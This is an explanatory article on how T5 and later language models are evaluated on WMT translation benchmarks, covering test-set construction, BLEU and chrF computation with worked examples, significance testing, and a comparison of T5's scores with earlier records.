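# How generative pretrained models such as T5 are evaluated on WMT translation benchmarks

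## WMT test sets and text-to-text models

Machine translation systems, which automatically translate text from one human language into another, are now neural networks. A growing share of them are general-purpose models, which developers train on a very large body of text and which can then translate, summarise or answer questions. T5, which Google researchers published in 2019, is an early example. It is a text-to-text model, meaning that it takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so it needs no special components for translation. The large language models behind today's chatbots work in the same way.

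Researchers often measure how well such a model translates using test sets from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. WMT began in 2006 as a yearly workshop and became a conference in 2016. Much of its work takes the form of shared tasks, in which organisers give every team the same problem and test material and compare the results under the same rules. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) lists ten shared tasks for the 2025 edition. The General task, the relevant one here, was called the News task until 2021, and its test sets from those years still have names such as newstest2014. Its organisers come from universities and companies, including Google and Cohere, whose own models appear in the rankings.

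### How one year runs

Each round starts with new texts for the systems to translate. For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues gathered texts in English, Czech and Japanese. Most were only weeks or months old, including news articles from February, posts on the social network Mastodon from March and April, and two chapters of an amateur story from April. Two Japanese short stories, from 1938 and 1942, were an exception. Fresh texts are less likely to be in the training data of the models under test. The organisers aimed for about 9,000 words in each domain, or type of text. Where they had enough material, they kept the documents that a difficulty estimator rated hardest.

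Professional translators then produce a reference translation of each source, which automatic metrics compare with a system's output. In 2025 a different partner sponsored each language pair, so several agencies did the translating. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the references may therefore vary across languages.

Teams receive the source texts without the reference translations, run their systems and upload the outputs within a short period. The *Ninth Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) gave teams four days, from 24 to 28 February, and WMT (2026) planned two weeks in June and July for 2026. In 2025, 36 teams took part. The organisers added 24 systems that nobody had entered: 20 large language models, three public translation services under code names, and NLLB, an older multilingual translation model. Small open systems compete in a constrained track, which requires teams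 to release their models and caps the size at 20 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). Closed commercial models run in the unconstrained track.

Next, human annotators mark errors in the outputs and score passages, and the official ranking follows their judgement. This is expensive, so in 2025 the organisers used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human judgement. In August they had also released an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warning that it might favour systems that use a metric to pick their final output from several drafts. For 2026, WMT planned to drop both the automatic selection and the preliminary ranking, and have people judge every system except obviously broken ones.

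At the end, the organisers of the shared tasks publish all the sources, references, outputs and human judgements. They present the findings at the conference. In Budapest in October 2026, the organisers presented their overview papers first, and the teams then described their systems at poster sessions, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

The WMT scores in model developers' reports usually come from running a model on a published test set after the competition, rather than from the competition itself. T5's developers, for example, scored their model on newstest2014 five years after the 2014 round. Developers of newer models now use WMT24++, which extends the 2024 test set to 55 languages and dialects, in the same way. Unlike in a live round, a developer who scores a model on a published set already has the references, chooses the metric and settings, and seldom hires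 annotators. Two scores on the same WMT texts can therefore differ greatly in reliability, depending on whether they come from a blind competition or a developer's own run.

### Directions and data sets

WMT treats each direction of a language pair as a separate test, since a system may do well from English to German and badly from German to English. In 2014 the task covered ten directions, to and from English for Czech, French, German, Hindi and Russian. The 2025 round had 16 directions with human judgement and 15 more with automatic scoring only. WMT lists 23 for 2026, including English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which have little written material to train on.

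Developers use three sets of data for each translation direction. A model learns from the training data, which are typically sentences in one language paired with their translations. Developers use validation data (also called development data) to check progress and choose settings during development. They use test data for the final measurement, which is meaningful only if the test data were not used in training or tuning. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, distributes a version of the WMT 2014 data in which newstest2013 belongs to the validation data and newstest2014 is the test set. For Russian and English, its *Dataset Card for "wmt14"* lists 1,486,965 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 3,003 test pairs.

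Last year's test set thus becomes this year's practice material, and sometimes training material too. For example, WMT (2026) lets teams in a related task on shrinking translation models fine-tune on test sets from past editions. The General task also no longer restricts what teams train on. In 2014, teams could choose to use only the training corpora that the organisers supplied, which made it clear what their systems had learned from, whereas outsiders mostly do not know what a commercial language model was trained on.

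### From news sentences to documents with instructions

The test texts have changed at least as much as the models. newstest2014 consists of about 3,000 sentences per direction, taken from news stories. Teams prepared their output with one segment per line, as the instructions for WMT's *translation task* show, and a segment was normally a sentence. Systems of the time translated each segment on its own, which leaves out much of what a translator has to deal with. For example, the German for "It closed early" depends on what closed, because "it" is *sie* for a bank and *es* for a museum. If that information is only in the previous sentence, a system that works line by line has to guess.

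By 2025, WMT used the document as the unit of its test sets. The English news portion of that year's test set consists of 14 opinion pieces, which Kocmi and colleagues divided into 94 segments of about 95 words each, keeping paragraphs whole and marking no sentence boundaries. The test set also includes social media threads with screenshots, fiction, dialogues, short video clips and, for Czech, school exercises. For the clips, teams received the recording and an uncorrected machine transcript. This material is more realistic, but it includes fewer independent texts. The English fiction portion comes from two chapters of one story, so a system's score there depends heavily on how well it translates a single amateur writer's prose.

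The 2026 round added instructions on how to translate each text. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), the announcement to participants, says these might cover a formal or informal voice, a glossary, a file format such as HTML that must be preserved, or a writer's habits, such as internet slang and "yhuuu" spellings. Systems that take in only text can still compete and may ignore the instructions, but annotators count a failure to follow them as a translation error.

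*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test set for 16 of the 23 directions. The set has 3,277 documents in six domains. Nearly two thirds are transcripts of spoken language, and only 259 are news, which once made up the whole test. Software texts arrive as JSON, a format for structured data, and a script rejects translations that break the structure. A WMT26 result therefore partly measures whether a system can follow instructions and keep a file intact. newstest2014 did not test these abilities, so a model's scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

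References have also changed. For 2026, WMT encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and many directions have no human reference at all. Kanojia and colleagues had none for ten of their 16 directions, so they built pseudo-references. They collected translations from seven models, used automatic metrics to select one per document, and in some cases edited the selected translation by machine.

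### Source-original text, target-original text and translationese

A test pair consists of a source and a reference, but the pair alone does not show which was written first. In an English-to-German test, for example, an English journalist writes "Taxpayers will foot the bill", and a translator produces the German reference. This pair is source-original because the text was first written in the language the system translates from.

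Suppose a German journalist writes "Am Ende zahlt der Steuerzahler die Rechnung", and a translator renders it as "In the end, the taxpayer pays the bill." The organisers can still use this pair to test English-to-German translation by giving the system the translator's English as the source and keeping the journalist's German as the reference. The pair is target-original, meaning the text was first written in the target language, so the system has to translate the English back into German.

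The English in the second pair is correct but shows signs of translation from German. It follows the German word order, uses "the taxpayer" in the singular as German often does, and has plain words in place of the idiom about footing the bill. Such traits are called translationese. They make the text easy to translate back into German almost word for word, while a system has to know the idiom to translate "foot the bill". Translationese can still appear in a source-original test, but in the reference, which is then the translation.

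The WMT 2014 organisers mixed source-original and target-original text. They took about 1,500 sentences from each language of a pair, had them translated into the other, and used the combined set in both directions. About half of newstest2014 is therefore target-original in either direction. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used source-original texts for every direction, arguing that translationese in the source can make an evaluation less accurate.

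### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining is the first stage of training a text-to-text model and uses most of the computing. The developer feeds the model a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and hides part of each passage, either words in the middle or whatever comes next. The model assigns probabilities to the possible missing words, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the right words more probable. This doesn't require anyone to label the text. After enough repetitions, the model has learned vocabulary, grammar and many facts. If the collection contains several languages, it may also have learned some translation, since web pages often exist in more than one language.

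Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. For translation, these are mostly source texts paired with good translations. This training changes the model's parameters again, usually making it better at the task and sometimes worse at others. Kocmi and colleagues counted 23 submissions in 2025 that altered a pretrained model through some form of further training. Three more trained adapters, which are small additional modules that leave the original model unchanged.

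Prompting changes no parameters. The user writes a request in ordinary language, adds the source text and perhaps a few sample translations, and the model produces a continuation. Eight submissions in 2025 relied on prompting without any training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate entry, which covered all 23 directions with two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team prompted each model for a translation, prompted it seven more times for an improved one, and used Gemini to compare the candidates in pairs and choose a winner. Annotators of such an entry judge the result of many model calls, so its rank does not measure the quality of either model's first attempt.

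### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which means that it has two parts. The encoder processes the whole source at once. It turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens to its left and to its right. The decoder then builds the translation one token at a time, and at each step it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens it has produced so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. If *x* is the source and the output *y* has the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the model gives that output the probability

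p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x).

Translating with such a model means either searching for an output for which this product is high or sampling one according to the probabilities.

A decoder-only model has no encoder. The instruction, source and translation form one running text, which the model extends token by token. The same product applies, with the instruction and source together in place of *x*. In the usual design, each token draws only on those before it, so the model's representations of the first words in a source sentence cannot take account of the last ones. The translation comes after the complete source and can draw on all of it. This design gives up the encoder's two-sided view of the source, but it is simple and serves translation, conversation and programming alike. Language models of this kind dominated WMT by 2025. The most common starting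 points were the Qwen models, with seven submissions, and EuroLLM, with six. Six outside teams still reported using an encoder-decoder.

### Text, model, output, score, claim

A developer who claims that a new model translates better than its smaller predecessor bases that claim on scores. The scores depend on the texts selected, the model's training, the prompt, the number of attempts, and the metric or annotator used to score the output. One such metric is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that the output shares with a reference translation.

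The choice of pseudo-references can distort the scores based on them. Kanojia and colleagues scored the WMT26 systems against their pseudo-references, 23 per cent of which GPT-5.5 had produced. GPT-5.5 ranked first on chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, but human annotators ranked it eighth.

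## How BLEU and other overlap metrics are computed

Overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF compare a model's output with a reference translation. They need no neural network or bilingual reader, so a developer can score a whole test set in seconds. Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive. BLEU soon became the usual measure of translation quality in research papers.

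### The BLEU formula

To compute BLEU, a program first splits the output and the reference into tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. It then lists the n-grams in each text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "on the mat" is a 3-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the output ÷ all n-grams in the output

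An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, known as clipping, the output "the the the the" would have a 1-gram precision of 1 against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains the word once, clipping reduces the precision to 1/4.

The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

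BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the output in tokens and r is the length of the reference. The penalty is necessary because a system could otherwise reach a high precision by translating only the easy parts. An output that is too long needs no separate penalty because the extra words already lower the precisions.

### A worked example

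Take the reference "The cat sat on the mat ." and the output "The cat is on the mat .", each with seven tokens.

| n | n-grams in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | all except "is" | 6/7 |
| 2 | 6 | "The cat", "on the", "the mat", "mat ." | 4/6 |
| 3 | 5 | "on the mat", "the mat ." | 2/5 |
| 4 | 4 | "on the mat ." | 1/4 |

The lengths are equal, so BP is 1. The product of the precisions is 0.057, its fourth root is 0.489, and the score is 48.9. One wrong word out of seven lowers the score by about half because every longer n-gram that contains it also fails to match.

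Suppose the system outputs only "on the mat ." All its n-grams match, so all four precisions are 1. The output has four tokens and the reference has seven, so BP is e^(−0.75), or 0.472, and the score is 47.2. This fragment leaves out the cat but scores almost as high as the complete sentence.

Longer n-grams account for much of the difference between systems. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, scored systems that translated European Parliament debates into English. The systems for Spanish and Finnish had fairly close 1-gram precisions of 62.6 and 56.1 per cent, but their 4-gram precisions were 14.7 and 7.8 per cent, and their BLEU scores were 28.9 and 20.2.

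### Paraphrases and smoothing

BLEU does not match synonyms. Suppose the source was the Russian sentence *Koshka sidela na kovrike*. Russian uses the same verb form for "sat" and "was sitting", and a *kovrik* can be a mat or a small rug, so "The cat was sitting on the rug ." is also a correct translation. Against the reference above, its precisions are 5/8, 2/7, 0/6 and 0/5. A single zero makes the product zero, so the translation scores 0. The wrong translation "The cat sat on the dog ." scores 64.3.

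Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. The usual method, exponential smoothing, counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter of a match, and so on. The paraphrase then has 3-gram and 4-gram precisions of 1/12 and 1/20, and scores 16.5. Another method adds one to the matches and to the total for every n above 1, which gives 27.3. A third puts 0.1 in place of each zero count, which gives 8.8. All three are legitimate, so a BLEU score for a single sentence means little unless the smoothing method is known. No smoothing method accounts for the fact that the paraphrase is right and the dog is wrong.

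### One score for the whole test set

Partly for this reason, researchers compute BLEU over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores. They add up the matches and the totals for all sentences before dividing. If a test set consisted of the cat sentence with "is" and the paraphrase with "rug", the pooled precisions would be 11/15, 6/13, 2/11 and 1/9, and the score would be 28.8. The average of the two sentence scores would be 24.4 without smoothing and 32.7 with exponential smoothing. The pooled score is the same with or without smoothing because no pooled count is zero. In a real test set of thousands of sentences, pooled counts are rarely zero.

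Pooling also gives long segments more weight than short ones, and lets a slightly long translation offset a slightly short one elsewhere. However, a single bad segment can lower the score for the whole test set. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, took a system's output for the 2020 Japanese-to-English test and replaced its last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score for the whole test set fell from 25.5 to 18.7. When they deleted the sentence instead, the score did not change.

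### How settings change the score of identical output

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, showed that BLEU is a family of metrics whose settings papers often omit. Post repeatedly scored one online translation service's output for 12 translation directions of the 2017 WMT test, changing only how the text was processed. Changing the tokenisation alone moved the score by about one point on average and by up to 1.8, which is more than the gain many papers report for a new method.

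| Change in scoring | Test | BLEU before | BLEU after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's tokeniser instead of a common alternative | German to English, 2017 | 31.2 | 33.0 | Post |
| Ignoring capital letters | German to English, 2017 | 33.0 | 34.2 | Post |
| Two references instead of one | English to Finnish, 2017 | 22.04 | 25.25 | Post |
| Replacing rare words with a placeholder | English to Finnish, 2017 | 22.2 | 25.4 | Post |
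| Standardising punctuation and splitting words more finely | Chinese to English, 2020 | 36.6 | 39.5 | Marie and colleagues |

Tokenisation affects which n-grams match. If a tokeniser leaves punctuation attached to words, "mat," and "mat." are different tokens, and the output gets no credit for the noun. If it splits "rich-text" into three tokens, one correct word produces three single-token matches and a few longer n-gram matches. Ignoring capitals lets "The" match "the". With two reference translations, an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in either one. Older systems often replaced rare words with a shared placeholder, and it is an easy mistake to process the reference in the same way, which lets one unknown word match another.

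Two versions of the 2014 English-German test set are in circulation, as Post pointed out. The one released for the competition has 2,737 sentences, because the organisers had removed about a tenth of the material after finding problems. They later corrected and restored that material, bringing the total to 3,004. Many papers do not state which version they used.

### What a SacreBLEU signature fixes

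Post released a program, SacreBLEU, to make scores comparable. It downloads the WMT references itself, so that users do not process them, and applies its own tokenisation to both texts. With each score it prints a signature that lists the settings, for example:

nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp

This signature records a single reference, unchanged capitalisation, the standard WMT tokeniser (13a) and exponential smoothing. The full signature also includes the metric and the program version. The entry "eff:no" means that BLEU always uses n-grams up to length 4, even if an output is too short to contain a 4-gram. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster BLEU for use during training, still recommends SacreBLEU for published scores.

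Two SacreBLEU scores may not be comparable, because users can change the settings. *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng, Yee and colleagues, 2019) used the 13a tokeniser for three directions and the "intl" tokeniser for English to Russian. T5's developers also used "intl". SacreBLEU's signature records these settings, but not what a user did to the text beforehand. Marie and colleagues obtained both 36.6 and 39.5 from SacreBLEU by altering the output and the reference before running it.

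Scores on different test sets are not comparable either, even when their signatures match. One of the English-to-German systems that Ng and colleagues built scored 33.62 on newstest2017 and 46.66 on newstest2018. Because the system was the same, the 13-point difference comes from the texts and their references. Similarly, a higher score in German than in Finnish does not show that a model translates better into German.

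### Characters and subwords: chrF and spBLEU

Matching whole words works poorly for languages that put a lot of grammar into word endings. The Finnish for "in my house" is the single word *talossani*. A system that outputs *talossa*, "in the house", has most of the word right, but BLEU counts it as a complete mismatch.

chrF, introduced in 2015, compares sequences of characters instead. It uses lengths from 1 to 6 and normally ignores spaces. The precision P is the average share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, and the recall R is the average share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. The score combines them:

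chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R), with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision. Omissions lower the recall, so chrF needs no brevity penalty. For *talossa* against *talossani*, P is 1 because every sequence in the shorter word also occurs in the longer one. R is the average of 7/9, 6/8, 5/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, or 0.668, and the score is 71.6. chrF can also give partial credit to a word with the wrong meaning. *Talosta*, which means "out of the house", scores 49.3 against *talossa*.

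A variant, chrF++, adds single words and word pairs to the character sequences. chrF is also more stable than BLEU because it hardly depends on tokenisation. In the experiment by Marie and colleagues, the processing that raised BLEU from 36.6 to 39.5 raised chrF only from 65.3 to 65.9.

A tokeniser that splits text on spaces works poorly for languages written without spaces between words. It may treat a whole Japanese clause as one token, which will almost never match the reference. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, the same Japanese output scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. Only some languages have their own tokenisers, and some of these may have several.

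*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced spBLEU to avoid the need for language-specific tokenisers. FLORES-101 is a set of 3,001 sentences translated into 101 languages, including Burmese and Khmer, which do not mark word boundaries with spaces. Its developers trained one tokeniser on text from all the languages, giving extra weight to languages with little text so that the vocabulary would suit them too. The tokeniser has a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces, from single characters to frequent words, and can split a sentence without needing its word boundaries marked. spBLEU is calculated in the same way as ordinary BLEU, but with these pieces in place of words.

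In a test of whether spBLEU orders systems the same way as BLEU with a tokeniser suited to the language, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders) was 0.99 for French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, but only 0.41 for Tamil. BLEU on single characters did worse for Chinese, at 0.75, and for Tamil, at 0.31. spBLEU therefore offers one procedure for all languages, though a score of 20 does not mean the same quality in Tamil as in French. SacreBLEU also includes a second spBLEU tokeniser, from the later FLORES-200, so a paper that reports spBLEU must say which tokeniser it used.

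### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

If one system scores 26.7 and another 26.6, the order might be different on another set of sentences. For a metric that averages sentence scores, a standard formula gives the margin of error. BLEU pools its counts, so the formula does not apply. Koehn proposed bootstrap resampling instead, which estimates how much a score would vary by drawing new test sets from the old one. To compare two systems on 300 sentences, a researcher proceeds as follows:

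1. Draw 300 sentences at random from the test set, putting each back after drawing it. Some sentences will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute BLEU for both systems on this new set, and note which one scores higher.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. If one system wins at least 95 per cent of the time, treat the difference as statistically significant.

The same draws give a margin of error for a single system. Dropping the 25 highest and 25 lowest of its 1,000 scores leaves a range that serves as a 95 per cent confidence interval. Koehn checked this on 100 separate sets of 300 sentences, using a system that scored 28.9 on all 30,000 sentences together. The interval contained 28.9 for 97 of the 100 sets.

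How often the test detects a difference depends on the size of the difference and of the test set. With 300 sentences, it detected a true gap of 2.0 BLEU in 65 of 100 sets. With a true gap of 0.5, it found the better system significantly better in 12 sets and significantly worse in one. Even with 3,000 sentences, about as many as in newstest2014, it detected the 0.5-point gap in only three of ten sets. These figures are specific to the systems Koehn compared. The scores of two very similar systems vary together, so a smaller gap between them can be significant. Still, the figures suggest that a half-point difference on newstest2014 is weak evidence without a significance test.

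The example of 26.6 against 26.7 is a real one, from two systems in the 2017 English-to-German task. According to the documentation of SacreBLEU, the bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.31, where researchers usually require less than 0.05. On chrF, the same outputs score 55.9 and 56.3, with a p-value of 0.024. A difference can therefore be significant on one metric and not on another. The program also offers approximate randomisation, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' outputs at random and checks how often a difference as large as the real one appears. Both methods remain in wide use, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*

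The bootstrap assumes that sentences are independent, but neighbouring sentences share a topic and a writer, and tend to be similarly easy or hard. When Koehn scored one system on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, the BLEU scores ranged from 21 to 37, compared with 27 to 31 for sentences spread across the whole collection. In recent WMT sets, dozens of segments can come from a single story, so resampling segments one by one makes the result look more certain than it is. Resampling whole documents is safer.

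A larger problem is that the significance test accounts only for chance in which sentences were selected. If a metric is biased towards a certain kind of output, testing on more sentences will make the wrong result look more certain. In the 2020 Japanese-to-English task, the NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU higher than Tohoku University's, a difference that Marie and colleagues found to be significant. The difference in chrF was not significant, and human annotators ranked the Tohoku system first.

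### An audit of 769 papers

Marie and colleagues also studied how researchers used these tools, reading 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. Of these, 98.8 per cent reported BLEU and 74.3 per cent relied on it alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1 per cent relied on BLEU alone. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89 per cent of these never appeared in a later translation paper at the same conferences. One reason may be that a familiar metric allows comparison with older work. Reviewers could also insist on BLEU, and one wrote of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave no BLEU scores.

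Significance tests were most common in 2011, when 65 per cent of papers reported one, and became much rarer after 2016. The audit counted papers that did not mention a test as not having run one, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40 per cent of papers compared their own results with copied ones, often without SacreBLEU. Researchers cannot run a significance test against a copied score, because the test requires the other system's output. The compared systems had often been trained on different data, too. In an experiment by Marie and colleagues, reducing the maximum length of training sentences from 120 tokens to 60 lowered an English-to-German system's score from 30.9 to 26.6 BLEU, and papers seldom mention this filtering. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4 per cent) relied on BLEU alone, ran no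 significance test, and compared their scores with copied ones from systems trained on different data, without using SacreBLEU.

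## How T5 and later prompted models are run on WMT

T5's developers trained a separate copy of the model on each language pair before testing it. With later models such as GPT-3, a researcher can prompt for a translation with no further training. Both methods produce translations and a score, but T5's score measures how well the model translates after training on that language pair, while a prompted model's score measures how well it translates without that extra training.

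### From web text to a T5 translation

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, tested T5 on translation from English into German, French and Romanian. The same network also summarises texts and answers questions, so they put a short prefix stating the task before each source sentence. For example, they trained the model to turn "translate English to German: That is good." into "Das ist gut." The exact wording of the prefix made little difference, which is unsurprising because the model sees the same prefix in fine-tuning and testing.

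A tokeniser first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. The developers built this vocabulary from ten parts English web text to one part each of German, French and Romanian, so that it would cover the languages of the translation tests. The encoder and decoder share the vocabulary, which also limits T5 to a fixed set of languages. The model cannot write Chinese, for example, because the vocabulary lacks the characters.

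The pretraining text, called C4, is about 750 GB of web pages from April 2019. The developers kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 99 per cent. During pretraining, they removed 15 per cent of the tokens, mostly in short runs, and trained the model to supply them. Given "Thank you … me to your party … week", for example, the model must produce "for inviting" and "last". The final models processed about 1 trillion tokens in this stage.

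Raffel and colleagues pretrained these final models on a mix of unlabelled English text and examples from the test tasks, including WMT translation pairs. They set the proportions by dataset size, counting the German and French sets as 1 million examples each and the unlabelled text as 710,000 examples for the smallest model and 133 million for the largest. The smallest model therefore trained on about 1.4 English-German pairs for every passage of unlabelled text, and the largest trained on one pair for every 133 passages. The five models differ in size and in how much of their pretraining was translation.

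In the standard procedure, the model was then fine-tuned for 262,144 steps on the WMT training pairs for one direction. A copy of the model, called a checkpoint, was saved every 5,000 steps, about 52 in all, and the one with the highest validation score was kept. The validation and test sets were newstest2013 and newstest2014 for German, newstest2014 and newstest2015 for French, and the 2016 validation and test sets for Romanian. Selecting the best of about 52 checkpoints makes the validation score slightly too high, so a separate test set is necessary.

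### Beam search and the length penalty

Raffel and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding to turn the model's token probabilities into a translation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose "Das" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Dies" has 0.4, but the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.4 after "Das" and 0.9 after "Dies". Greedy decoding chooses "Das" and ends with a sentence probability of 0.20, although the sentence starting with "Dies" has a probability of 0.36.

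T5's final test scores come from beam search with a width of 4. At each step, the search extends the four best partial translations by every possible token and keeps the four best results. In the example above, it would keep both first words and find the better sentence.

Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a plain search favours short translations. The length penalty corrects for this. With the usual formula, a candidate of n tokens receives the score

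log p(y | x) ÷ ((5 + n) ÷ 6)^α, with α = 0.6 for T5.

For example, without the length penalty, a candidate of 8 tokens with a log probability of −6.0 scores higher than one of 12 tokens with −7.0. With the penalty, the scores are −3.77 and −3.75, so the longer candidate scores slightly higher. The setting can therefore affect BLEU, which gives lower scores to translations that are too short.

Finally, the developers scored the output with SacreBLEU version 1.3.0, using exponential smoothing and the "intl" tokeniser.

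### Scores for the five model sizes

| Model | Parameters | English to German | English to French | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 26.7 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 30.9 | 41.2 | 28.0 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 32.0 | 41.5 | 28.1 |
| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 31.8 | 42.6 | 28.2 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.1 | 43.4 | 28.1 |
| Earlier best, as listed by Raffel and colleagues | | 33.8 | 43.8 | 38.5 |

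Increasing T5 from 60 to 220 million parameters clearly improved its scores in every translation direction. A further fifty-fold increase, to 11 billion, added 2.2 BLEU points in French, 1.2 in German and 0.1 in Romanian. Raffel and colleagues wrote that their largest model did best on every task, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.1 higher in Romanian.

Small differences in BLEU, such as the 0.2 points between T5-Large and T5-3B in German, may be due to chance. Two training runs of the same model give different scores because they start from different random weights and use the data in a different order. To measure this variation, Raffel and colleagues trained their 220-million-parameter baseline ten times. The standard deviation of the BLEU score was 0.11 for German, 0.09 for French and 0.11 for Romanian. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.15,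 so a 0.2-point difference is weak evidence that one model translates better. They scored the ten runs on the validation sets with greedy decoding, and larger models may vary more or less than this one.

### The gain from pretraining

Raffel and colleagues also trained the baseline from scratch on each translation task. In another experiment, they replaced the unlabelled English text in pretraining with a mixture of all their labelled tasks, including the translation pairs. The BLEU scores below are for the validation sets.

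| Direction | No pretraining | Pretraining on English text | Pretraining on labelled tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.86 | 26.98 | 26.81 |
| English to French | 39.77 | 39.82 | 40.13 |
| English to Romanian | 24.04 | 27.65 | 28.04 |

Pretraining on English text added 3.6 BLEU points for Romanian, which has the smallest training set, and 1.1 for German. For French it added 0.05, which is less than the variation between runs. Raffel and colleagues explain that the French training set is large enough for the model to learn the task without pretraining.

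The last column suggests that the English text itself contributed little to translation. Without it, scores were slightly higher in French and Romanian but clearly lower on the other tasks. However, both pretrained models trained for three times as many total steps as the one without pretraining, so longer training may explain some of their advantage.

### Comparing T5 with the earlier records

T5 set new records on 18 of 24 tasks, but Raffel and colleagues reported that it fell short on all three translation tasks. They suggested this was mainly because its unlabelled training text was only in English and because, unlike most of the best earlier systems, it did not use back-translation.

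To improve English-to-German translation with back-translation, for example, a developer first trains a German-to-English system and uses it to translate ordinary German text into English. The developer then adds the pairs to the training data, with the machine's English as the source and the original German as the target. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al., 2018) did this with 226 million German sentences and obtained the 33.8 in the table of T5 scores.

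*Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (Lample and Conneau, 2019), the source of the Romanian record, provides good support for both explanations. Pretraining a model on text in more than one language before training it on Romanian-English pairs raised its score from 28.4 to 35.3, about twice the gain that T5 got from pretraining on English text when translating in the opposite direction. Back-translation raised a similar model's score from 35.6 to 38.5.

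Raffel and colleagues also warned that the record German result used the "much larger" training set from WMT 2018. This is misleading for the paired data, because Edunov and colleagues left out the largest collection and trained on 5.18 million pairs, compared with about 4.5 million in the standard 2014 set. The main difference was the back-translated German.

A larger problem is that two of the three earlier records do not measure the same thing as T5's scores.

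| Direction tested with T5 | T5's test set | What the earlier best measured |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | newstest2014 | English to German on newstest2014 |
| English to French | newstest2015 | English to French on newstest2014 |
| English to Romanian | newstest2016 | Romanian to English on the 2016 test |

For German, T5-11B and the record were tested in the same translation direction and on the same year's test set. T5-11B scored 1.7 points lower, although Edunov and colleagues used the "13a" tokeniser and Raffel and colleagues used "intl". Raffel and colleagues chose the right version of the record for this comparison. Edunov and colleagues also reported 35.0 for the same output, calculated on text they had tokenised themselves, which would have made the gap look larger.

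T5-11B's French score of 43.4 and the earlier, higher score of 43.8 from Edunov and colleagues come from different years' test sets. Edunov and colleagues' system scored 40.91 on newstest2015, the set used for T5, which is 2.5 points below T5-11B. The different tokenisers may account for part of this gap, but changing the tokenisation moved scores by at most 1.8 points in Post's experiments, so T5-11B may well have been the better French system.

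The 10.4-point gap in Romanian compares scores for opposite directions. T5's 28.1 is for translating English into Romanian, while Lample and Conneau's 38.5 is for translating Romanian into English. These scores use references in different languages, so the difference between them doesn't show which model translates better. Lample and Conneau's best score for English to Romanian is 33.3, from a model trained without any translation pairs. This suggests that T5 did trail in Romanian, but the two teams processed their text differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

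The published comparison thus supports the claim that T5 missed the record in German, probably gets French wrong, and says little about Romanian.

### mT5, the multilingual successor

Google researchers released mT5 in 2020 to extend T5 beyond a few languages. They pretrained it on web text in 101 languages, with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. It has the same encoder-decoder design as T5 and comes in five sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters.

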